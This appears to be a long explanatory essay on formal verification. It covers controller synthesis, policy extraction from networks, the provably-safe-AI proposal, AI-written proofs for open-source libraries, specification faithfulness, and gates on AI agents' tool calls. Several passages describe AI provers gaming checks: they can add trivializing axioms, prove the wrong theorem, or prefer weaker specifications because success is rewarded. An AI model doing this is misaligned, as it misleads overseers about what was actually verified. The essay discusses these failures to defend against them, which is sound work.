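In 2024 NIO counted more than 600,000 cars with SkyOS, but that figure includes older versions that do not use seL4, so fewer run the verified kernel. Using seL4 also does not give a car all the protections the HACMS aircraft had. The proofs apply only if the manufacturer leaves the verified code unchanged and runs it on a processor the proofs cover. The manufacturer must also divide the software so that, for example, the entertainment system has no route to the brakes.

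## Program synthesis for controllers and policies

Engineers could verify seL4 because it is a program with parts and invariants that a proof can refer to. A trained neural network has no such structure, so most of the methods so far check its outputs instead. Another option is to have a computer search for a controller that is a readable program, and then verify that program. Reinforcement learning researchers call a controller a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each state.

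### Guessing, checking and trying again

The usual search method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a loop described in *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020). A learner proposes a program that works on a short list of inputs. A verifier then searches all possible inputs for one on which the program breaks its specification. Any such input, called a counterexample, goes on the list, and the learner tries again. The search ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists. In the original version, according to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), a person supplies a partly written program, called a sketch, and the learner fills in the blanks.

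For the braking car, the sketch could be "brake when d is below c·v²", with c left blank. The brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop. Suppose the learner starts with c = 0.05. At 20 m/s, this rule brakes only when the obstacle is less than 20 m away. The verifier returns the counterexample v = 20, d = 30, where the rule does not brake even though the car needs 40 m to stop.

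The car brakes in that state only if c is above 0.075. A learner that picks 0.08 would soon get another counterexample, such as d = 35, and its guesses could approach the right value without reaching it. A learner that also uses the stopping distance can calculate c = 40/20² = 0.1 directly. The rule is then the stopping condition, and no counterexample exists if the car can start braking at any instant.

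The controller in the original example decides only every 0.1 seconds, and a verifier that models this finds a new counterexample. At 20 m/s with 41 m left, the rule lets the car accelerate. At the next decision, the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 39 m left and needs 40.8 m to stop. No value of c fixes every such case. The distance required to accelerate safely is 0.1v² + 0.14v + 0.014 metres, and at very low speeds the last two terms exceed any multiple of v². The search can succeed only with a sketch that has three blanks.

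The same loop can find certificates. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) uses it to find a Lyapunov function, which is a score like the one for the cart on a track. The score is positive everywhere except at the target and keeps falling as the system moves. In a small example, the learner first proposes g(x) = x, which fails because it is negative for negative x. Given a counterexample, it then proposes x², which passes.

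A synthesized program is only as reliable as the verifier that checked it. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* notes that some versions of CEGIS use a verifier that can find counterexamples but cannot show that none exist. A program that passes such a verifier has passed a hard test but has not been proved correct.

### CESAR

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) aims to synthesize a whole control envelope instead of a single controller. CEGIS does not suit this goal. An envelope that permits nothing is always safe, so a search for any correct envelope can stop there. The best envelope is the safe one that permits the most, and no single bad state can show that a more permissive safe envelope exists.

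In CESAR, the user supplies the equations of motion, the possible actions and the safety requirement, and leaves blank the conditions under which each action is allowed. CESAR treats finding these conditions as a game, written in an extension of differential dynamic logic. One player picks the actions and tries to keep the system safe, while the other decides how long each control period lasts, up to a limit T, and tries to cause a violation. The states from which the first player can keep the system safe forever make up the largest possible safe region.

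Computing that region directly would require analyzing an endless loop, so CESAR starts with a weaker player that must choose one action and keep it forever. In the main example, a train must stop before the end of its permitted track. Braking forever keeps it safe exactly when d > v²/2B, where d is the distance left, v is the speed and B is the braking rate. CESAR then allows an action if taking it for one control period T leaves the train inside this region. For acceleration at rate A, this gives the condition from the first section. That formula holds for every A, B and T, unlike c = 0.1, which is right only for brakes of 5 m/s².

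Sticking to one action is not always enough to stay safe. In one test problem, a robot that can move only left or down is in a corridor with a corner. From the horizontal stretch, either action alone eventually leads into a wall, so the robot has to go left and then turn down at the corner. CESAR therefore also considers players that may switch actions a limited number of times. Allowing one switch adds the horizontal stretch to the safe region, provided the robot cannot cross the corridor's whole width in one control period. Otherwise it might miss the turn.

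CESAR solved all eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each on a laptop, and KeYmaera X then proved every resulting envelope correct in 8 to 44 seconds. Six of the envelopes are optimal, meaning they allow every action that is safe in the model, although Kabra and colleagues ran the optimality tests by hand. The equations of motion in the other two problems have no solution that CESAR can use directly, so it used approximations, and those envelopes may forbid some safe actions.

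CESAR is limited mainly by arithmetic, since it relies on the same doubly exponential procedure as KeYmaera X. The test problems are small, but CESAR ran past a 20-minute limit on one of them until the team made it simplify formulas along the way, which cut the time to 26 seconds.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

CESAR needs equations and a safety requirement, but many tasks come with only a score to maximise. Neural networks learn such tasks well, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method that uses a trained network to teach a decision tree, which is easier to verify. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action.

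A student trained only on the teacher's own actions performs badly, because it soon makes a mistake and reaches a situation the teacher never encountered. VIPER therefore lets the student act and records what the teacher would have done in each state the student reaches. It also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have the worst consequences. For the braking car, the moments just before the last chance to brake would get the most weight, and the empty road would get little.

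On Pong, the network achieved a perfect score of 21. VIPER matched it with a tree of 769 nodes, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues then measured how much the inputs could change from a given state without changing the tree's action, which took under 3 seconds per state. For a neural network trained on the same task, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth.

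One test used a simplified Pong in which the player bounces a ball off a wall. A 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that it never loses, the solver Z3 found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so translating it into a tree had introduced the fault. Either adding one node to the tree or lengthening the paddle fixed the fault, and in each case Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. The team could not prove this for the real game because they had no equations for how it behaves.

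A policy can also score perfectly and still lack a desired property. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, both the network and the tree trained to imitate it scored full marks, but neither was stable, meaning neither reliably brought the pole back to upright. The task rewarded only keeping the pole from falling. Bastani and colleagues had to use a conventional controller as the teacher instead to get a tree they could prove stable.

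Trees get large on harder tasks. For a simulated running robot with many joints, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace one decision through a tree like this but cannot work out what it will do in general. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that an extracted tree performs poorly if it cannot approximate what the teacher does.

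### A racing driver written as a program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs that drive a simulated racing car. Their sketch let a program switch between several PID controllers, which correct an error according to its current size, recent total and rate of change. The search started from a program that imitated a trained network, then repeatedly tried similar programs to find ones that imitated the network better. One resulting program controls the accelerator with a single if-then-else statement and uses only two of the car's 29 sensors.

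Without the sketch, 12 hours of search found no program that could complete a lap. Without the network as a guide, the search succeeded only on the easier of the two tracks, with lap times about twice as long.

The programs were slower than the networks, taking 61.6 seconds per lap compared with 54.3 on the easier track, and 159 compared with 110 on the harder one. But they steered more smoothly, and they finished every race on four tracks they had not been trained on, while the networks crashed on all four.

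Many researchers took results like this as evidence that programs cope better with new situations. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for speed and trained new networks. On the harder track, only four of 15 training runs produced a network that could finish, but all four networks also finished both of the unseen tracks that Verma and colleagues had paired with that track. They also lapped the training track in 2:24, faster than the program. The 13 networks that learned to finish the easier track were slower than the program, but ten also finished one of the unseen tracks and nine finished the other. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage in tasks that need a structured memory,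 such as a stack, but the racing results are not good evidence for that.

The main remaining argument for the racing programs is that they can be verified, but the verification results were modest. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49. They also proved bounds on the commands, but these are of little use because the simulator already clips the commands. They did not prove that the car stays on the track, which would require a model of the car and the road.

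### Extracting programs from small networks

VIPER and the racing programs imitate a network's behavior without examining its internals. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that tries to extract the algorithm from the network itself. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

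MIPS first trains the smallest network it can find that does the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. Next it looks for a pattern in the hidden states. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, for example, these numbers equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 or 5, so the network is probably storing a whole number. After decoding the values, MIPS tabulates how they change at each step, searches for the simplest formula that fits the table, and writes it in Python.

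In the network that added two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry bit. Michaud and colleagues then used the Dafny verifier to prove that the resulting program adds binary numbers of any length, which testing the network could not have shown. They did the verification step by hand.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and 13 of the tasks MIPS solved were ones that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The 62 tasks include only those that a network had learned perfectly, so every failure was a failure of translation. Some networks were too noisy for their hidden values to round to the right whole numbers. Others stored information as continuous quantities, for example to find the most frequent digit so far. This table compares the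 cost of the translations:

| Method and task | Network | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VIPER, Pong | 21 points | 21 points |
| VIPER, running robot | 4,189 points | 4,014 points (4% lower) |
| Racing program, easier track | 54.3 s per lap | 61.6 s (13% slower) |
| Racing program, harder track | 109.7 s per lap | 158.9 s (45% slower) |
| MIPS, 62 small algorithms | All 62 correct | 32 correct |

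### Language models as the learner

In most of these searches, a person had to supply the form of the answer, such as c·v². Language models can now propose the form too. *BarrierBench* (2025) has a language model suggest and refine templates for barrier certificates, while a solver checks each candidate. The model can propose a controller along with the certificate. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) trains a language model to write the certificate itself as a formula, and reports a higher success rate and faster results than existing numerical and neural methods. In such a system, the language model's mistakes slow the search but don't compromise safety, because an independent checker rejects bad candidates.

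Other projects have language models write the whole policy. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) uses a language model to drive an evolutionary search over control programs, and reports that the resulting programs are competitive with neural networks and much easier to interpret. *Code to Control* (2026) does something similar for Atari games. The finished controller runs without calling a language model or planning ahead at each step, so it takes little compute to run. Many of the best controllers use the speeds of objects to predict where they will be, as a human programmer might.

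These programs are readable, but proving that one of them never loses would require a model of the game, which Bastani and colleagues lacked for Pong.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of AI-written programs with proofs. In vericoding, a person writes a formal specification and a language model writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Models probably did better in Dafny partly because it fills in much of the proof automatically. Adding a plain-English description made no significant difference.

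Bursuc and colleagues also report that success at the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% in 2024 to 96% in 2025. The models only had to restore missing hints in programs that were already correct. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts every program that at least one of several models verified. The best single model verified about 89%, which is the fairer comparison with 68%. Current models would probably do better.

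### The proposal to replace networks with verified programs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed applying this approach to the most capable AI. Under their plan, nobody would deploy a powerful neural network directly. AI would discover useful algorithms, people would write specifications with AI's help, and AI would turn the algorithms into code with a proof that it meets the specifications. Secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to write the code directly or to extract it from a trained network, as MIPS does.

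Tegmark and Omohundro argue that replacing a trained neural network with verified code need not make an AI weaker. Neural networks learn well because a computer can improve them through many small adjustments, whereas the space of programs is much harder to search. Once a network has been trained, however, ordinary code could carry out the same computation just as efficiently. People would not have to understand the proofs, because a simple program can check them. A checker for one widely used proof system takes only 300 lines of Python, and even a superintelligent AI could not get a false proof past a correct checker.

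Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need to be as capable as a human before it can turn everything it knows into code, which could be too late. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) was more hopeful. He argued that cats cannot write down any of what they know and people can write down a modest part, and conjectured that the share grows with intelligence. If so, superintelligent AI might be easier to control than today's models. The conjecture rests on two data points, although language models' recent progress at writing controllers and proofs is consistent with it.

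The smaller cases give the proposal some support. VIPER's Pong tree lost no performance, and the extracted adding program came with a proof that the network lacked. But code that matches a network is not necessarily easier to verify. Any network can be written out as a long list of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and that program behaves identically and has as many combinations of cases to check. A proof needs structure, such as the carry in the adding program, and nobody knows whether what a large network has learned can be expressed in a structured program of manageable size. The 9,757-node tree for a simulated robot is a discouraging sign, though a better method might find something shorter.

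Policies that act on raw images have so far been hard to translate into programs. VIPER's decision tree for Pong took the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input rather than the screen image, and Verma and colleagues left camera input to future work. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent methods for visual games rely on a neural network to identify the objects first. A verified program that relies on such a network can still act wrongly when the network misidentifies an object, and a monitor that relies on a camera has the same weakness.

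Language is probably harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the inner workings of language models appear "far too messy" for easy verification, and that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. MIPS handled networks whose hidden state had at most 81 numbers, and it failed when they stored continuous quantities. Language models store many such quantities.

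For tasks that call for open-ended judgement, the obstacle is the specification. *Provably safe AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a plan in which one AI turns "no-one can fly this plane into a building" into formal mathematics and another writes software that provably satisfies it. Only the first AI has to be trustworthy, but its specification could be as hard to read as a neural network. Another post, *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, raises the question of how a specification can refer to things in the real world. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave specifications to humans and start with simple ones, such as requiring valid credentials to get into a computer.

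They also argue that their approach is the only way to guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI might find it. This reasoning holds for a computer whose behaviour the axioms describe completely. But the proof may be far too long to find or store, since a machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ states. The argument also does not cover the physical world, which the axioms only approximate.

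*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* more modestly keeps large models as assistants behind independent checks instead of replacing them. Tegmark and Omohundro also allow for networks that nobody can translate. They suggest that such an AI could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, which needs a specification of safe actions but no understanding of the network.

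## AI-written proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs AI that can write long proofs about real software. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, reported that AI could now do this for one narrow but useful kind of property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A library is code that other programs reuse, for example to decompress a file or read an image, so one bug in it can affect thousands of programs.

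### From fuzz tests to theorems

All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzz-testing open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library. A fuzzer runs it on vast numbers of semi-random strings and records any that make it crash. This finds many bugs, but testing even the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible eight-byte strings at a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

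A fuzz test is already most of a specification, because its author has decided which functions to call and what must not go wrong. What remains is to replace "the inputs the fuzzer happened to try" with "all inputs". As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the property to prove was in effect

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally

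where a normal exit excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, which are checks that programmers put into the code themselves. Claude proved this for 239 entry points, about two per library.

A simplified decompressor shows how a proof can cover every input at once. Suppose the program keeps a counter r of the free bytes in its output space. At each step it reads a length n from the file, writes n bytes and subtracts n from r. The proof needs the invariant that r always equals the number of free bytes. If the code checks n ≤ r before every write, the invariant still holds after each step, and no file can make the program write outside its space.

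If the code checks only that r, the number of free bytes, is above zero, a file can make the program write 5 bytes when only 3 are free. Worse, a 32-bit counter that cannot hold negative numbers turns 3 − 5 into 4,294,967,294, so the program continues as if four gigabytes were free. The proof fails at the subtraction, which shows where the bug is.

Claude found hundreds of bugs during the work. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report from РБК-Украина, describes one in which a counter could drop below zero during decompression and cause an out-of-bounds write. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers favour small inputs because they run faster, so they had little chance of triggering it. A third was a security hole in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude also wrote patches, then wrote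 proofs for the patched code.

### Proofs about machine code

The proofs concern compiled machine code for RISC-V processors rather than source code. Leip (2026), describing a separate project in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says the main reason to verify binaries is that it shrinks the trusted base. A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translates correctly, and it needs a mathematical model of the whole programming language. A proof about the binary doesn't depend on the compiler and needs a smaller model, and the method works for programs written in any language. It also doesn't require rewriting the software, whereas the HACMS team rewrote its software in Ivory.

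The drawback of these proofs is their length. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they total about 180 million lines for Rocq, an established proof assistant. A binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

The work took a few weeks. Much smaller proofs used to take years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites six years and about 150,000 lines for the Feit-Thompson theorem in algebra. At the pace of the seL4 project, roughly 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. That comparison overstates Claude's achievement, since machine-written proofs can be longer than necessary, and proving that code does not crash is much weaker than proving that it matches its specification, as seL4 did.

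Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher and colleagues built an AI tool that verified the Signal messenger's protocol, a smaller job than the 123 libraries, in half a day for under $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months. In July 2025, Category Labs spent four person-weeks writing a Rocq proof by hand to verify a payment rule for a blockchain. It now thinks AI agents could do over 95% of such a proof, leaving about one day of work for a person.

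Long proofs also need organisation. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described an earlier stage, when Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but needed a human "project manager" to oversee the whole proof. When Anthropic set Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The effort succeeded on a platform that kept a graph of the statements still to prove and their dependencies, so agents could see what to try next.

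### What the library proofs leave out

The proofs cover only what the 239 fuzz tests reach. If a test never calls some function in a library, that function can still contain anything. The proofs also assume:

- The program runs in a single thread. Many serious bugs arise when two threads change the same data at once.
- The program is statically linked, meaning that all its code sits in one file. Most ordinary programs load shared libraries when they start.
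- Linux behaves as a mathematical model of it does, with a fixed memory budget.
- The processor works as specified.

These theorems also don't cover the binaries most people run. They apply to RISC-V, but most phones use Arm chips and most servers use x86, and compiling the same source for another chip gives a different program. Leip's project, by the security company Zellic and its partner V12, works on x86, which is harder to model. Zellic and V12 have published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof about the whole run of an ordinary x86 Linux program.

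The figure of 239 counts only successes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. Where Claude had to change a library's code, the theorem applies to the changed version, so users benefit only once they install it.

### Why the prover can be untrusted

Nobody has read the 180 million lines of proof, and nobody needs to, because Rocq checks them. Like Platzer's provers, it has a small proof checker, called the kernel. For example, if earlier steps have established P and "if P then Q", a step that concludes Q is valid. This check does not depend on what P and Q are about or where the steps came from. The kernel rejects invalid steps, so a wrong guess by Claude only wastes time.

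The main concern is therefore the kernel. Mathematicians face the same issue with the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, which runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, another proof assistant. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs like any other software, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages. A false proof would have to get past all of them, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

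The checker's small size matters a great deal. Linux has a different kind of checker, the eBPF verifier, which decides whether a program is safe to run inside the operating system's core. It has grown large and has no complete proof of correctness. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that Claude found more than 100 bugs in it.

A dishonest or careless prover can still cheat by adding an axiom, a statement the kernel accepts without proof, that makes the theorem trivial. This is easy to catch because Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on. It is much harder to catch a prover that proves the wrong theorem, because the kernel can check that the proof establishes the statement but not whether the statement is the one people wanted.

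People can therefore skip the proof, but they have to read the theorem and every definition it uses. This takes little work for the 123 libraries, because all 239 theorems have the same form and can share one model of the processor and one of Linux.

Proving a richer property takes more work. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes AlphaProof Code, a framework in which people direct teams of AI agents. It proved that the compiled Arm version of Signal's encryption library matches a formal specification. The agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million showing that the binary's instructions implement it. They flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. If that means 1% of the Lean, it is about 65,000 lines, over seven times the length of seL4's C code.

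### A correct proof of the wrong thing

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, September 2026) argues that proofs are now easy enough to produce that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells the expertise they say is still needed, but most of their evidence comes from published benchmarks.

If an AI reads a program and describes it in Lean, the proof is about the description, which may not match the code. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent across several machines. Claude returned more or less the textbook version of Raft, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. In a model of ZooKeeper, a similar system, the AI kept old votes that the real program overwrites.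 Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

Proving things about the binary largely removes this problem, because the proof is about the instructions that run. The proof still relies on a model of the chip and the operating system, but many people can inspect and reuse that model. When this isn't possible, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code with a fixed program instead of an AI, so that fixing a bug in the translator once fixes it everywhere. They also suggest running the model of the code and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

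Even people who are careful about proofs can end up with a paper, a formal proof and code that don't match. Anthropic's FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a given language model wrote a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system has a paper, a Lean version and running code, and that its developers do not promise that all three agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

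The other problem is that the specification may not match what people want. Here is an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. An AI had to turn this deliberately wrong step into a formal statement:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI wrote the step down faithfully except that it declared x to be a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, so none of them is 5 and the assumption can never be true. Any conclusion follows from a false assumption, so the false step becomes provable. The cruise control in the first section that could not speed had the same flaw. All the specially trained translators in the benchmark made silent changes like this, and those that were best at translating correct statements did it most.

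Specifications that are too weak are probably more common than impossible assumptions. A specification of sorting, for example, must require both that the output be in increasing order and that it contain the same items as the input. With only the first requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. An AI rewarded when a proof succeeds has a reason to prefer the weaker specification.

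Engineers can catch some of these mistakes mechanically. Finding one concrete input that satisfies the assumptions shows that they can be met. If the specification accepts a deliberately wrong program, it is too weak. Asking another AI to judge the specification is less reliable. In one study of Verus specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, also warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. The same article quotes the head of Antithesis, a software-testing company that spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws in the verified code by testing it.

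### When the AI has to guess the rule

Fuzz tests were a convenient source of specifications because a crash is wrong in any program. Logic bugs are harder to detect. A database that returns the wrong row does not crash, so someone has to know what the program should do to recognize the error.

In December 2026 Anthropic published a test, described by Help Net Security, that separates knowing the rule a bug breaks from reasoning about that rule. Claude Mythos 5 received the old source code of four projects containing 21 known logic bugs, including nine from the database SQLite and eight from an image library. In some trials the model was also told the rule that the bug broke, and in the others it had to work out the rule from the code. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a bug counted as found if the unpatched and patched versions gave different results on one of them.

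| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading and testing the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by AI | 0 | 2 |

An informal correctness proof is a written argument that the code follows the rule, made without a proof checker. Where the argument fails, there may be a bug. Given the right rule, this method found every bug. Without it, the method did worse than reading the code, probably because a careful proof of the wrong rule is wasted effort. Symbolic execution runs a program on algebraic symbols instead of particular values. In the symbolic execution trials where the model was given the rule, it found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic engine confirmed only two.

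Twenty-one bugs is a small sample, and the models may have remembered some of them. Without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall at least 8 of the 10 bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most 1 of the 11 disclosed afterwards.

Newer models are also getting better at guessing the rule. Reading code without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15, including five of the nine that no model could recall. The bottleneck is real, but it may not last.

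### Turning intentions into specifications

In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Microsoft researcher Lahiri treats this step as the main challenge for AI-written software and describes options that trade effort against assurance. The option that takes the least effort is for an AI to show the user a few test cases chosen to expose a likely misunderstanding. For instance, "Remove the duplicates from 1, 2, 2, 3" could mean 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, and one question settles it. The next option is postconditions, statements that must hold whenever a function finishes. Lahiri cites AI-written postconditions that caught real bugs earlier methods had missed. The options that take the most effort and give the most assurance are full specifications for proof, and special-purpose languages in which a task description is precise enough for a computer to generate correct code from it.

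For the braking car, a test case would be "at 20 m/s with 41 m to go, brake". This is easy for anyone to agree with, but it covers only one situation. A postcondition such as "whenever the function returns 'accelerate', the acceleration condition holds" covers every situation, but a reader has to know why the acceleration condition is the right formula.

Sometimes the only full description of a program's intended behaviour is another program. Anthropic's October work included an interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of Python. To check that description, the team ran over 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. OpenNET reports that 99.95% gave the same result, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for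 the zlib compression format follows the published standard. In that case people had already agreed on the intended behaviour in writing, so it only had to be translated into mathematics.

Benchmarks for verified code differ in whether the model has to write the specification. The vericoding benchmark supplies it. CLEVER, a set of short programming exercises in Lean, also makes models write the specification from an English description, then prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude Code on CLEVER. They judged Claude Code's specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, but CLEVER's own check accepted only 81.3%.

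The disputed sixth shows how hard specifications are to grade. "Arguably valid" leaves room for more than one reading of the English, and a benchmark can be graded against only one. Scores are lower on harder material. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time, so about a third of the statements that compiled meant something else. Real software is usually messier than benchmark problems or graduate-level mathematics because much of what people want from it is not written down. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot foresee everything that goes wrong once people start using an application.

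### Control software for vehicles and robots

The software in these studies mostly takes an input, computes an answer and stops. A controller runs for as long as the machine does, and its answers are useful only if they arrive on time.

A proof that a controller's software never crashes would be useful, because a monitor can't protect anyone once it stops running. But it would not rule out the errors that matter most. If a programmer got a sign wrong in the braking car's monitor, for example, the monitor would allow the car to accelerate while travelling at 20 m/s, 38 m from the obstacle. The car would then hit the obstacle even though the program exited normally every time.

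The closest examples are in the embedded software and hardware that vehicles rely on. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes giving an AI agent some old proofs in SPARK, a programming language for software whose failure could kill people. The code had not changed in seven years, but the proofs no longer worked with the latest prover, and repairing them by hand would have taken several days. Ishii's proofs about the Autoware driving system had to be redone for a similar reason. Quick repairs would matter a lot for vehicles, which stay in service for decades while their software and tools change. Harmonic builds AI provers and has an agent that handles C, the language of much control code, and Verilog, a language for describing chips. Inc. Russia reports that chipmakers including Nvidia are testing it.

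Unlike most programs, control software has a specification that is already exact in parts. The acceleration condition is a single inequality, and VeriPhy has already turned such a condition into a verified program for a small robot. AI provers could make that step much easier for each new vehicle. HACMS isolated the helicopter's old software because verifying it would have taken too long. With AI provers, proving that the old code never crashes, in addition to isolating it, now looks feasible, though an aircraft's software would quickly violate the assumption that the code runs in a single thread.

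The theorem for the libraries requires a program to exit normally but sets no time limit, so showing that a program meets its deadlines would require a separate proof.

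## Verified limits on the actions of AI agents

The library proofs in the last section show that programs do not crash. But an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, can do a lot of harm without crashing any program. For example, it might cancel the wrong passenger's flight, pay an invoice twice or email a customer list to a stranger.

### What replaces the safe region

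The braking car's safe region followed from its equations of motion, which predict where each action leads. Nobody has such equations for the effects of sending an email, and gatekeepers, which the next section covers, would need a model that predicts the effects of actions in each domain. Most current work on agents instead sets rules for the actions themselves. The safe region is then the set of histories that break no rule, where a history is the list of everything the agent has done so far.

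*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies which rules a gate can enforce. A gate is code that receives each tool call before it takes effect and either allows or blocks it, much like a shield in reinforcement learning. For example, an assistant might be allowed to send any one recipient at most $1,000 a day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. If a recipient's total for today is $700, the gate allows a further payment of $300 but blocks one of $400. It therefore maintains the invariant that each total is at most $1,000, whatever calls the model makes.

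The car's controller has to look ahead because a moving car can reach a state where a crash is unavoidable. This gate does not need to, because a blocked payment leaves the history unchanged. An agent that has broken no rule of this kind can therefore always comply by doing nothing.

Ray proved that a gate can enforce a rule without ever obstructing a compliant agent exactly when every violation happens at a definite moment and the gate's records are enough to recognise that moment. Daily limits and "send nothing after the user revokes access" both meet these conditions. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first, because a missing confirmation could always still come. Blocking the payment would obstruct an agent that was about to confirm it.

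Some rules depend on meaning. To enforce "never email personal data to anyone off the approved list", the gate has to rely on a fallible judge, usually another model, to decide whether a text contains personal data. For any such judge there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and needless blocks, and Ray shows that no wrapper using the same information can beat it. Measurements taken without the gate may also not predict how well it will work, because a blocked agent tries something else.

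### Rules that ordinary code can check

A symbolic guardrail is a rule on tool calls that ordinary code checks before each call runs. Developers more often write the rule into the model's instructions or have a second model judge each action, but both methods leave some chance of a violation. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a realistic rulebook ordinary code could enforce.

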